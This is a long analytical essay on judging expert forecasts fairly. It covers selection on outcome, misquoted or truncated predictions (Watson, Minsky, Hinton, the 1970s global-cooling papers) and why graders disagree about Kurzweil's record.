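The evidence from the Wall Street Journal is weaker than the theory. A critical post on the blog Daily Speculations notes that the data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. According to the post, the measure was how often an economist strayed more than 20 percent from the average forecast when the outcome did too, and it had a correlation of 0.53 with the economist's average error. The blogger objects that people who stray far from the average will naturally have larger errors.

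That is true, but it doesn't refute Denrell and Fang, who propose roughly the same mechanism. The short period is a better objection. The United States had no recession in those three years, so the economists most worried about a downturn had no chance to be proved right. The gap between bold and cautious economists might have been smaller over a period that included 2008.

### The economists who foresaw 2008

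After the financial crisis, newspapers selected on the outcome both when they praised the few who had warned of it and when they blamed the profession as a whole. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines including "He told us so", from the Guardian, and "How did economists get it so wrong?", from the New York Times.

Roubini was among those who did warn of the crash. In a piece carried by the public radio station WBAA (2012), a reporter recalled Roubini telling him in 2005 that the American housing bubble would burst and cause a severe recession. Other leading economists told the reporter that this was a fringe view. In the *Fortune* article *4 Economic Doomsayers You Can't Afford to Ignore*, Colvin (2016) used such warnings to argue that leaders should seek out opinions they disagree with. He recalled that in 2006 and 2007 few people wanted to hear from Roubini, the fund manager Jeremy Grantham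 or the economist Robert Shiller, though all three were right about the coming crash.

Roubini also made forecasts that failed. Institutional Economics' *Roubini*, a blog post, quotes several that the journalist Joe Keohane had gathered. In October 2008 Roubini forecast that the authorities would have to close the markets for a week or two. In January 2009 he forecast that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but by December it was just under $80. In March 2009 he forecast that the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it never did, and it ended the year above 1,100.

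Keohane chose these forecasts because they failed, just as Colvin recalled the earlier warnings because they came true, so they don't establish that Roubini was one of the reckless forecasters. All of the examples are accurate, but they don't give a hit rate. Calculating one would require collecting every dated forecast that Roubini published over, say, ten years, and doing the same for economists whom nobody remembers.

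The charge against the rest of the profession has a similar weakness. An economist who gave a crisis a 10 percent chance in each of the ten years up to 2008 and saw one crisis in that time was well calibrated, even though she thought a crisis unlikely in the year it came. A single year can't show whether she was right. But a single crisis is strong evidence against a forecast that nearly ruled one out, such as one chance in a thousand. A fair critic would therefore quote economists who said a crisis couldn't happen, not those who said it probably wouldn't.

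### A list that only failures can join

Collections of failed forecasts are the purest case of selection on the outcome. Keenable's web page *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists one failed forecast from each of 29 researchers, founders and commentators. The forecasts date from 1950 to 2025, and every deadline had passed by 28 August 2026. Twelve are from the last ten years, including John Zimmer's forecast that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

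The list excludes forecasts that came true, so its hit rate is always zero. In the odds formula, the chance that a correct forecast is remembered is 0, so the remembered odds are 0 whatever the true odds are. The 29 misses could have come from 58 forecasts, 50 percent of them correct, or from 2,900 forecasts, 99 percent of them correct. Including only one forecast per person removes further information, because someone who was wrong once in fifty forecasts looks the same as someone who was wrong every time.

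Keenable acknowledges much of this, describing its page as curated and "not an exhaustive census" and grading how clear each failure is. It also warns that some entries are weak. Marc Benioff's figure of a billion AI agents by the end of 2025 was a company goal, Alan Turing's forecast depended on how much memory computers would have, and Shane Legg had stated a probability. Marvin Minsky disputed the quotation attributed to him. Strict rules about what counts as a forecast would exclude several of these.

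Patterns within the list may also result from selection. Keenable observes that forecasters are allowing less time, and gives two examples from 2025, with deadlines of three to six months and of one year. But a forecast from 2016 could be on the list with a deadline ten years away, while one from 2025 could be there only if its deadline came within about twenty months. The time between forecast and deadline would therefore shrink towards the present even if forecasters hadn't changed.

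The direction of the errors is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Eleven of the twelve recent forecasts expected too much. The other expected too little. It was by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who forecast that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era. But people who look for missed deadlines search for sentences like "AI will do this by 2025", and doubters would seldom have set a deadline. The list leaves out the experts and superforecasters who wrongly thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad very unlikely by July 2025.

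One good entry in a list like this is still enough to refute the claim that well-informed people don't make confident forecasts that fail. Each entry also lowers the highest hit rate the forecaster could have. If a person made 20 dated forecasts and critics have found 8 clear failures, the hit rate is at most 60 percent, even if nobody has checked the other 12.

The entries can also suggest why forecasts fail. In Keenable's reading, recent forecasters were usually right about the direction of progress and wrong about its speed or scope. One entry fits this well. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Keenable counts this as a miss, because later estimates for major companies were around 25 to 30 percent. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had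 written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that September. His forecast was about a year late at his own company, a much smaller error than Zimmer's, but Keenable treats the two errors the same. To find out whether short deadlines cause failures, a researcher would need to know how many forecasts with short deadlines came true.

The list could be the start of a proper study. A researcher could collect every dated forecast the same 29 people published and grade them all. The hit rate would come out too low, because she would have chosen people who had each failed at least once. If she left out one failure for each person, it would tend to come out too high. Suppose everyone in the field made ten forecasts, each with a 90 percent chance of being right. Among those with at least one failure, the average hit rate would be about 85 percent under the first method and about 94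 percent under the second. Reporting both rates would show readers roughly how much the choice of people matters.

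## Quotations out of context and quotations never said

Critics usually present failed forecasts as quotations, and some of those quotations are misleading. In a few cases nobody said the words, and in others the supposed speaker denies saying them. Some are real but leave out a date, a condition or a hedge. Others are accurate and complete, but come from an expert whose view few colleagues shared.

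Quote-mining means searching a body of text for passages that support a case and presenting them without context that would change their meaning. Because the sentences are real, a reader who checks only that they exist won't notice anything wrong. Every quotation leaves something out, but Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* points out that this is a fault only when it changes the meaning, and that the shorter the passage, the more its meaning depends on the words around it.

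### Watson's five computers

"I think there is a world market for maybe five computers" appears in many lists of bad predictions, usually attributed to Thomas Watson, the chairman of IBM, and dated 1943. Slides for a computing course at Portland Community College present the attribution as fact.

Nobody seems to have found a record from that time of the remark attributed to Watson. Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, asked readers of the Freakonomics website for help with the line on behalf of the Yale Book of Quotations, which he edits. The earliest source he had was *Facts and Fallacies*, a collection of failed predictions published in 1981, 38 years after the supposed remark. A biography of Watson on the IEEE Computer Society website marks the quotation "probably apocryphal".

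The date of a quotation's first known appearance depends on how thoroughly people have searched for it. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) puts the earliest mention in 1986, on the internet forum Usenet, and suggests that it may have come from a newspaper article. The 1981 book is five years older, and someone may yet find an earlier source. The versions also differ in their wording ("maybe five" or "about five") and in the speaker, since Shapiro names Thomas Watson Jr. and most lists name his father.

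IBM says people misunderstood something the younger Watson told shareholders on 28 April 1953. He was talking about a single model, the IBM 701. He told them that the company had taken its plans for the machine to some 20 organisations, expecting orders for five, and "came home with orders for 18". According to History of Computer Communications, IBM had already had to double the planned rent, and Watson was amazed that customers still agreed to pay. IBM had therefore underestimated demand by a factor of 3.6, but for one model, not for computers in general.

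It is hard to prove that someone never said something. One contributor to a Unix Heritage Society mailing list guesses that Watson may have made the remark after all, and that in 1943 there probably was a market for only about five of the giant machines then available. That is possible, but so are a great many other quotations, and a researcher should leave this one out unless somebody finds a record from the 1940s.

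Writers usually attribute the line "everything that can be invented has been invented" to Charles Duell, the American patent commissioner in 1899, but searches of his writings have not found it. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote in 1843 that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". He was marvelling at how fast new inventions were reaching his office and didn't expect them to stop.

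### Minsky's three to eight years

The quotation that Marvin Minsky disputed is a harder case because it has a date, a named reporter and a printed source. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

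Without a recording, we have only Minsky's word against Darrach's and some indirect evidence. Minsky wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is about 25 or 30 years, Darrach's version would mean that Minsky had cut his estimate by more than two thirds in three years, which makes Minsky's denial more plausible. But Darrach wrote that he had put the forecast to other researchers, and that many of them thought it somewhat wishful and suggested fifteen years. He is unlikely to have done that with a forecast he had made up, though he could have misheard it.

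A researcher can keep a disputed forecast in the data, label it, and report the hit rate with and without it. In a sample of several hundred forecasts, the difference will be tiny. In a list with one entry per person, such as Keenable's, the disputed sentence is Minsky's entire record. The 1967 forecast would be a better entry, since he wrote it himself and nobody disputes it. It also failed, but its deadline was in the 1990s, while the *Life* forecast's was 1978.

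### What Hinton said about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, did say that "people should stop training radiologists now". A video shows him saying it at a conference in Toronto in autumn 2016. People who quote him today often add that he gave radiologists five years and that there are still plenty of radiologists.

The recording is a little different. Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

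Hinton's "Stop training radiologists" is advice, which can be good or bad but can't come true. His claim that AI would do better than radiologists is a forecast, and its later deadline was autumn 2026. He clearly implied that radiologists would lose their jobs but gave no date for that, so the number of radiologists in 2021 doesn't show whether his forecast about AI's performance was right.

Restoring the context doesn't always help the speaker. The short version of Hinton's forecast leaves out that he said it might take ten years, which makes him look more reckless than he was, but it often leaves out "completely obvious" as well. Someone who calls an event completely obvious and then doubles the time allowed was either less sure than he sounded or careless about dates. A grader assigning probabilities might read his forecast as about 80 percent within five years and 95 percent within ten,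 and should say that those numbers are her own.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account is useful, but he gave it knowing how things had turned out, so the recording is better evidence. Ken Olsen, the head of the computer maker Digital Equipment, said in 1977 that there was no reason for anyone to want a computer at home. According to a message on the Unix Heritage Society's list, he later explained that he had meant computers that run a house. That sounds plausible, since his 1977 audience was the World Future Society, but he also gave his explanation in hindsight, after personal computers had made the remark famous.

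Sometimes a quotation misleads only because its historical context is missing. The Portland slides also include a 1949 line from *Popular Mechanics* that computers in the future "may weigh no more than 1.5 tons". This sounds foolish to people with laptops, but the leading computer of the day weighed about 30 tons, so the magazine was correctly forecasting that computers would become far lighter.

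### Whether the full passage repairs the damage

Readers who look up the original passage may still be misled by a quotation taken out of context. In experiments published in the *Journal of Communication* in 2005, the communication researcher Matthew McGlone showed readers a quotation without its context and later the original passage. They did not fully correct their first impression. McGlone calls quoting out of context "contextomy", a word that the journalist Milton Mayer coined to describe how the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* cut up passages from the Talmud.

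To measure such an effect, a researcher has to compare people who read the excerpt and then the full passage with people who read only the full passage. Suppose people who read only the full passage rate a forecaster's judgement at 6 out of 10, those who read only the excerpt rate it at 3, and those who read both rate it at 5. The full passage has reversed two thirds of the excerpt's effect, but the rating is still one point lower than it would have been without the excerpt. A researcher who compared only the last two groups would miss that remaining point, and the correction would look successful.

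McGlone's result fits a large body of research on the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read about an event, then read that one of the details was false, and answer questions about what happened. Many keep using the false detail, even when they remember, understand and believe the correction.

Truncated quotations may be especially hard to correct because every word in them is true and the falsehood is only implied. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some people read that a man was a suspect in a crime, while others read an account that only hinted at his guilt. After a correction, those who had read the hint were more likely than the first group to keep drawing conclusions from what they had read, and a stronger correction didn't remove the difference.

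Headlines have a similar effect. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports a study in which students rated the people pictured in news stories. They felt less warmly about the victim when the headline was about the criminal. This matters for quotations because editors like to put them in headlines. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that a quotation in a headline often has no counterpart with the same meaning in the article.

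The damage to a forecaster's reputation may not always last. Evidence on whether retracted claims continue to affect impressions of people, as opposed to explanations of events, is mixed. In one set of four experiments, a retracted report of bad behaviour had no detectable lasting effect on participants' opinions of the person, although the way they gave their ratings may have hidden one.

These findings apply to graders as well as the public. A grader who first saw Hinton's forecast in a list of embarrassing mistakes will probably read the transcript less generously than one who had never heard of the forecast. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving graders the full passage first, without marking the famous excerpt.

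### One scientist out of four

The hardest fault to see is an accurate quotation from an expert whose views were unusual. A 1976 *National Geographic* article on the climate described the views of four scientists. Reid Bryson of the University of Wisconsin thought the decisive factor was cooling caused by aerosols, tiny particles that a growing population was adding to the air. Willi Dansgaard thought Europe might become cooler, but that pollution might "completely change the picture". J. Murray Mitchell, who had documented the recent fall in world temperature, noted that carbon dioxide might be having the opposite effect. Wallace Broecker thought several decades of rapid warming might be about to begin.

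A writer could quote only Bryson, including the date, his reasons and every hedge, and still leave readers thinking that scientists in 1976 expected cooling. Reading the rest of Bryson's remarks wouldn't correct this. The only remedy is to find out what the other scientists thought and how many of them there were.

Some opponents of action on climate change say that scientists in the 1970s agreed that the world was cooling or that an ice age was coming, and conclude that the present agreement about warming deserves no more trust. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) gives examples of this claim, from newspaper columns to a Michael Crichton novel in which a character recalls that all climate scientists had believed in a coming ice age.

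The claim has some basis. Mitchell had reported in 1963 that the world had been cooling since the 1940s, and by the early 1970s scientists widely accepted this, although it later turned out that most of the cooling was in the Northern Hemisphere. Harsh winters in 1972 and 1973 brought the subject to public attention, at a time when people were already worried about food supplies. Several magazines ran alarming stories. Peterson and colleagues went back to the ones that people cite most often and found that they contained a good deal else:

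| Article | The part that people quote | What else was in the article |
|---|---|---|
| *Science Digest*, 1973 | "Brace yourself for another Ice Age" | It would not come "within the lifetime of anyone now alive" |
| *Time*, 1974 | Odd weather might be "the harbinger of another ice age" | The only named scientist with a forecast thought the cooling might be temporary |
| *Science News*, 1975 | The possible approach of "a full-blown 10,000-year ice age" | Carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by half a degree by the end of the century |
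| *Newsweek*, 1975 | Cooling would cut harvests for the rest of the century | None of the four named scientists forecast the climate |

*Newsweek* reported that meteorologists were "almost unanimous" that cooling would reduce harvests, though they disagreed about the cooling's cause and extent. A quotation of the sentence about harvests fairly represents what *Newsweek* told its readers, but it is much weaker evidence of what meteorologists thought.

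In at least one case the quotation was incomplete. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former American energy secretary, quoted a 1972 report by the National Science Board, which advises the US government. In his version, the present warm period "should be drawing to an end", leading into the next glacial age. Senator James Inhofe used the same words in the Senate. The original sentence continues with "some 20,000 years from now", and the next one adds that it is possible, "or even likely", that human interference has already put the climate on a different path. By leaving out the date and the hedge, Schlesinger made a cautious remark about the distant future look like a failed forecast of an ice age.

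### Counting the papers

Peterson and colleagues replaced anecdotes with a count by searching the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, the journal *Nature* and JSTOR, a large collection of scholarly journals, for the years 1965 to 1979. Their main search terms were "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling". They also followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the subject. They left out conference proceedings but kept a few prestigious reports.

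They included a paper if it projected climate change over the coming decades or century, or discussed something that could cause it on that time scale. They left out papers about influences that nobody clearly expected to change soon, such as volcanic eruptions. They sorted the rest into three groups. Papers that estimated the warming from more carbon dioxide counted as warming, and those that estimated the cooling from man-made aerosols counted as cooling. The neutral group contained papers that projected no change, discussed both influences without choosing between them, or found that scientists knew too little to make a forecast.

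The result was 7 cooling papers, 20 neutral and 44 warming. An advance notice by Skeptical Science's *What 1970s science said about global cooling* gives 42 warming papers, but the published article lists every paper by name, and adding them up gives 44. The list also makes it possible to split the count by period:

| Years | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
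| 1970–1973 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 1974–1979 | 3 | 14 | 34 |
| **All papers** | **7** | **20** | **44** |
| Citations up to 1983 | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |

Peterson and colleagues stress that the cooling papers received only 12 percent of the citations. This adds little to the count of papers, since cooling papers were 10 percent of the total. Cooling and warming papers both averaged about 46 citations per paper, so other scientists paid about as much attention to a paper of either kind. A citation is also not necessarily an endorsement. Of the 325 citations of cooling papers, 144 went to a single 1971 article by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, and critics quickly pointed out flaws in it.

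Rasool and Schneider's article is also a good example of a claim quoted without its condition. They calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols could be enough to trigger an ice age, but wrote only that such an increase "cannot be ruled out". Later work showed that they had overestimated the cooling from aerosols and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. Their mistake was about how strongly the climate reacts, which is a separate question from how much people will emit, as it was with the old climate models.

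### Testing the count

A search for "global cooling" can miss papers about cooling because scientists didn't always use the phrase. Those who studied past ice ages could write instead about glaciation or the end of the present warm period. Peterson and colleagues used other search terms too, but they don't list them, so nobody can repeat the search exactly. They could include a paper from a journal outside the three archives only if another document led them to it.

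These gaps would have to be very large to change the result. For cooling papers to equal the 44 warming papers, the search would have to have missed 37 cooling papers, or about five in every six, and no warming papers. The limit on time scale is also reasonable, because a forecast of glaciation over thousands of years is not evidence that scientists thought an ice age was near. In 1976, for example, James Hays and colleagues forecast extensive glaciation in the Northern Hemisphere over the next several thousand years if humans had no influence on the climate.

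The neutral group matters more. If a critic moved all 20 neutral papers to the cooling side, there would be 27 cooling papers and 44 warming papers, so warming would still be ahead. But for 1970 to 1973, the same move would give 9 cooling papers and 7 warming papers. Nobody should classify the papers that way, because the neutral group includes the National Science Board report that Schlesinger cut short. Still, warming papers were not a majority in those four years, with 7 of the 16 papers against 3 for cooling. The count rules out an agreement on cooling in the early 1970s, but it doesn't establish one on warming.

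Most of the 71 papers are not strict forecasts either, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge, and few predict the temperature in a given year. Someone who calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counts as a warming author, even if she privately thought that cooling from aerosols would outweigh it. The rule treats both sides alike, but it measures which effects scientists were studying as well as what they expected.

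The best-known attempt to overturn the count came from Kenneth Richard, a blogger at the climate-sceptic site NoTricksZone, who listed 285 papers that he said supported a cooling consensus. Kirtley (2018) found several faults in the list in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, a reply for Skeptical Science, a site that exists to rebut climate sceptics. Richard had widened the period to 1960–1989, counted papers that only described the cooling since the 1940s, given no search terms and added no warming papers. Three papers appeared twice, and the numbering ran to 307.

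Richard's list included about a quarter of the papers in the 2008 study, and he counted them all as cooling papers. Peterson and colleagues had classified only seven papers as cooling, and five of those were on Richard's list. They had classified the other dozen or so papers that the list shared with their study as neutral or warming. This is quote-mining on a large scale. Almost any paper on the climate of the time had to mention the recent cooling, so a sentence about it is easy to extract.

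Kirtley has a side in this argument, but anyone can check the duplicates and the dates. His criticisms don't establish how many of the 285 papers do forecast cooling. To find out, graders could use a single set of definitions to classify the papers on Richard's list and the 2008 list, mixed together and without labels. That would also test the work of Peterson and colleagues, who set out to disprove a myth and don't report having anyone else classify their papers.

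### Papers, scientists and newspapers

Richard's better argument is a quotation from 1985. Stewart and Glantz, in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting*, wrote that a coming ice age had arguably been "the prevailing view" at the start of the 1970s. They thought opinion had shifted to warming by the end of that decade. They worked at an American centre for atmospheric research and were writing only about a decade after the events, so their impression deserves some weight. But they gave no count, and they referred to articles in the popular press as well as in scientific journals.

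They were criticising a National Defense University survey that had asked a panel of experts in the late 1970s to forecast temperatures up to 2000. Of the nineteen who answered the main question, four expected cooling, five expected warming, and ten expected little change. Peterson and colleagues cite the same survey, in which the experts collectively tended to expect slight warming rather than cooling.

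Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference comes from averaging. The band for little change ran from 0.05 degrees colder to 0.25 degrees warmer, so an expert at its midpoint expected a slight warming. Stewart and Glantz objected that averaging the views of people who disagree does not produce a consensus. They also noted that the organisers had picked the panel partly for its diversity, and that most of the members had no training in climatology. The survey is therefore weak evidence about climate scientists in general, but it contradicts the idea that nearly everyone expected cooling, and it supports warming less than the count of papers does.

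Counts of papers and counts of people can differ because some people write more papers than others. Schneider, the American climatologist William Sellers and the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko each wrote or co-wrote three of the 44 warming papers. Schneider appears in all three groups, with a cooling paper in 1971, a neutral one in 1972 and warming papers in 1974 and 1975. A critic could quote the 1971 paper as the view of a leading climate scientist and be correct about the words, the date and the author, but Schneider's later papers show that he changed his mind within a few years, as new evidence came in.

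Whether papers are the right population to sample depends on the critic's claim. A critic who claims that scientists agreed on cooling needs evidence about scientists, and papers and surveys are the best available. A critic who claims that the public heard mostly about cooling needs newspapers and magazines. Peterson and colleagues decided there were too many newspaper articles to assess. They argue that journalists didn't agree either, because in 1975 the *New York Times* published one article on a possible major cooling and another on a warming trend. Two articles from one newspaper can't show which story was more common.

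A researcher could find out what newspapers said about the future climate in the 1970s by drawing issues at random and counting their predictions. It would not be surprising if they predicted cooling much more often than the journals did. As Peterson and colleagues note, reporters need a recent event to write a story around, and the recent events were cold winters. If so, one could fairly say that the public got a distorted picture of what scientists thought, partly because of scientists like Bryson. That would be a reason to be careful with press reports of forecasts, but it wouldn't show that the scientists of the 1970s, as a group, made a forecast that failed.

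### Checking a quotation

An hour of checking would expose most false or misleading quotations. The researcher should start by tracing the quotation back to its original source from the book or website where she found it. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* gives an example. Ben Bradlee, the editor of the *Washington Post*, seemed to have said "To hell with the news" because he was interested only in causes. In the full passage, he was warning of what happens to editors who talk like that. The context apparently disappeared in a book by the politician Dixy Lee Ray, published a year after the conference where he spoke, and later writers who relied on her book would have repeated the mistake. If the earliest source she can find dates from decades after the supposed remark, as with Watson, the researcher should record the quotation as untraced and leave it out of the hit rate.

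A researcher who has found the source of a quotation should read beyond the quoted sentence. In the National Science Board report, the missing words were in the same sentence and the next one, and in John Mearsheimer's forecast about Europe they were in a footnote. For a speech, she needs a recording or transcript, because reporters shorten what they hear. Software may soon do part of this work. Song and colleagues trained a program on pairs of quotations that match in meaning and pairs that don't, so that it can flag a headline whose quotation has no match in the article. The program compares a headline only with its own article, so it can't be used to check whether the reporter quoted the speaker fairly.

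A researcher checking a quotation should record the day the expert spoke and the day by which the event was supposed to happen. When a quotation that gives only one of these dates looks foolish, the missing date is often the reason. She should also copy the expert's own words about confidence, including any that sound too sure, and say so if she replaces them with a number.

The last step is to look for the expert's other statements from the same year. These can expose a doubtful quotation, as Minsky's earlier book nearly does, or show that the expert gave different forecasts to different audiences. When the statements conflict, the researcher needs a rule she chose in advance, such as taking the most detailed statement or the one the expert wrote himself.

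Quotations of successful forecasts need checking as much as quotations of failed ones. Suppose a collection has 50 forecasts that came true and 50 that didn't, and ten quotations in each group are invented or distorted. A researcher who checks everything will be left with 40 of each and a hit rate of 50 percent. If she checks only the failures, because experts complain about those, she will have 50 successes and 40 failures, and the hit rate will rise to 56 percent. People invent successful forecasts as readily as failed ones, and an expert who benefits from an invented quotation has little reason to correct it.

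## Deciding whether a forecast came true

Two careful people can disagree about whether a forecast came true even when they know exactly what the expert wrote and when. A well-documented case is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil counted 86 percent of his 2009 forecasts as right. Volunteers counted 43 percent of the 2009 forecasts as right, and 24 percent of those for 2019. Dan Luu graded a list covering both years and counted 7 percent as right.

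### Why graders disagree

Some disputes about whether a forecast came true are over the meaning of a vague word. Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be "commonly used" in 2009. In a review of his own record, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he marks this correct because makers of image sensors were already stacking circuits. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie objects that the chips were a niche product. Analysts expected them to have only about 6 percent of the market outside memory chips by 2015, and Kurzweil cites almost the same projection to defend his forecast. The two men largely agree about the facts but disagree about how widely the chips had to be used to count as "commonly used".

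People also disagree about how much of a forecast with several parts must come true. Stuart Armstrong, who organised the volunteers, first graded ten of Kurzweil's forecasts himself, picked at random, and found five at least partly true. Another reader put the figure at 10 to 20 percent, because he wanted every part of a forecast to be right, while Armstrong required only most of it to be. Grading each part separately doesn't settle the dispute. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, so the passage scored 50 percent even though its only bold claim had failed.

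Graders also disagree about events that happen in the wrong year. Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would reach 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The IBM machine he cites as already running could do little more than a twentieth of that, and IBM planned to start up a machine in 2012 that could reach the full speed. He marks the forecast "essentially correct", his label for forecasts that he expected to come true within a year or two. To defend the label, he imagines that a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He would lose his bet with Mitch Kapor, but he thinks his forecast would still have been better than Kapor's, which he takes to mean that the test is centuries away from being passed.

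That is a fair argument about whose general outlook was closer. But Kurzweil also writes that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he took up forecasting to time his own projects. Rennie points out that a company that trusted the dates and launched products for a world with self-driving cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble. A grader can serve both purposes by recording the year the event happened as well as whether it met the deadline.

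Each extra year a grader gives forecasts to come true can raise the hit rate and will rarely lower it, because most technology forecasts stay true once they have come true. If she decides how much extra time to allow after seeing which events came late, she can choose almost any score.

Finally, graders get facts wrong. One commenter on the volunteers' results, which Armstrong published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), suggested that the volunteers might not know how far some technologies had spread, and that Kurzweil might overestimate their spread. Misunderstandings also tend to count against the forecaster. If a grader mistakes a forecast for another claim, that claim will probably be false, because most specific claims about the future are. The commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their verdicts, to distinguish those who didn't know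 the facts from those who disagreed about the wording.

### What hindsight does to an old text

Everyone who grades an old forecast knows what happened next, and that knowledge is very hard to set aside. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended judged that outcome more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

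People who know what happened can read the missing details into a vague forecast. Armstrong warned his volunteers about this with an invented forecast, "Two mighty towers will fall". A reader today thinks of 11 September 2001, but a reader in 1999 might have thought of two failing institutions, or of nothing in particular. He told the volunteers to give no credit for ambiguity and to ask whether someone who believed the forecast in 1999 could have profited from it.

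A similar check is to ask whether the generous reading was already true when the forecaster spoke. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. Rennie notes that smartphones, pocket computers and tablets were already on sale in 2005, so if such devices fulfil the forecast, it had come true before Kurzweil made it. Luu uses the same argument against Kurzweil's claim that displays in eyeglasses came into use by 2009, since pilots had head-mounted displays in 1999. The check doesn't work for forecasts that something will stay the same, which ought to be true from the start.

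Hindsight can also make a correct forecast look too obvious to count. Among Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, the volunteers gave the highest accuracy rating to his claim that a human underclass would still be an issue. It sounds trivial now, but Armstrong recalls that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. He had told the volunteers grading the 2009 forecasts not to mark anything down for being trivial. The difficulty of a forecast needs a separate rating.

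The date of grading can affect the verdict. The volunteers graded Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools and offices. He had forecast that most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. Both forecasts were false in 2019 but seemed to have come true a few months later, for a reason unrelated to his theory of technology. Armstrong had asked for verdicts as of 2019, which kept the pandemic from affecting the score.

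### Six gradings of Ray Kurzweil

The table sets out the main attempts to grade Kurzweil's forecasts:

| Grading | Forecasts | Graders | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009, from the 1999 book | Kurzweil | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009, from the same book | Kurzweil | 86% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 for 2009, from the same book | 9 volunteers | 43% |
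| Armstrong, 2013, second group | 171 of the same 172 | Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 30% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 for 2019, from the same book | 34 volunteers | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from Wikipedia, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Luu | 7% |

Kurzweil's figure of 86 percent comes from 147 forecasts, of which he calls 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct. He marks another 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Partially correct" can be a generous label, since he gives it to the forecast that people would create most text by speech recognition, although he concedes that they did not. Nine months earlier, according to IEEE Spectrum, he had counted 108 forecasts in the same book, with 102 entirely or essentially correct and 3 partially correct. A single grader can therefore change the result for a single book by dividing the text differently.

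Armstrong divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Each of the nine volunteers received them in a different random order and graded as many as they wished on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. The order was random so that even a volunteer who stopped after ten statements had graded a random sample. Armstrong allowed two extra years, so anything true by 2011 counted. The volunteers made 531 assessments, about three for each statement. Of these, 228 were "true" or "weakly true" (43 percent, though Armstrong's summary gives 42), and 245 were "false" or "weakly false".

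The volunteers on Youtopia could choose which statements to grade, and Armstrong left out two of his rules for them, including the rule to grade only the exact statement made. They were harsher than the other group: 30 percent of their grades were true or weakly true, and 57 percent were false or weakly false. Both groups were given nearly the same statements, so the 13-point gap comes from who graded, what they chose to grade and what instructions they had.

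For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong recruited 34 people, 24 of whom graded all 105 statements. Half of their assessments were a plain "false". They were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality, which they marked false.

Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent, not the list Kurzweil had graded. The Wikipedia list paraphrases forecasts from several dates, and by a rough count 41 of its 67 entries concern 2019 and only 15 concern 2009. Luu read each entry as written and left out those that were too vague to score or whose facts weren't worth looking up. He accepted 4 of the remaining 59 as correct. Including a few arguable entries would make it 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

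### How much of the gap is leniency

Kurzweil and Luu both graded some of the same forecasts for 2009, so their verdicts can be compared directly. Here are six about computers:

| Forecast for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct: they need not be gone yet | No: they were nowhere near disappearing even in 2022 |
| Displays built into eyeglasses are in use | Correct: the army and some consumers had them | No: such limited use existed in 1999 |
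| Computers range in size from rings to books | Essentially correct | No: only the book-sized ones were in use |
| Interest in neural nets and genetic algorithms is growing | Correct | No: interest in neural nets took off in 2012, and the forecast needs both |
| A $1,000 computer does a trillion calculations a second | Correct | Undefined: the measure means little |
| Work has begun on reverse-engineering the brain | Correct | Undefined: too vague |

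Kurzweil accepts all six, while Luu rejects four and sets two aside. These six aren't a random sample, but they show that the choice of list is not the main reason for the gap.

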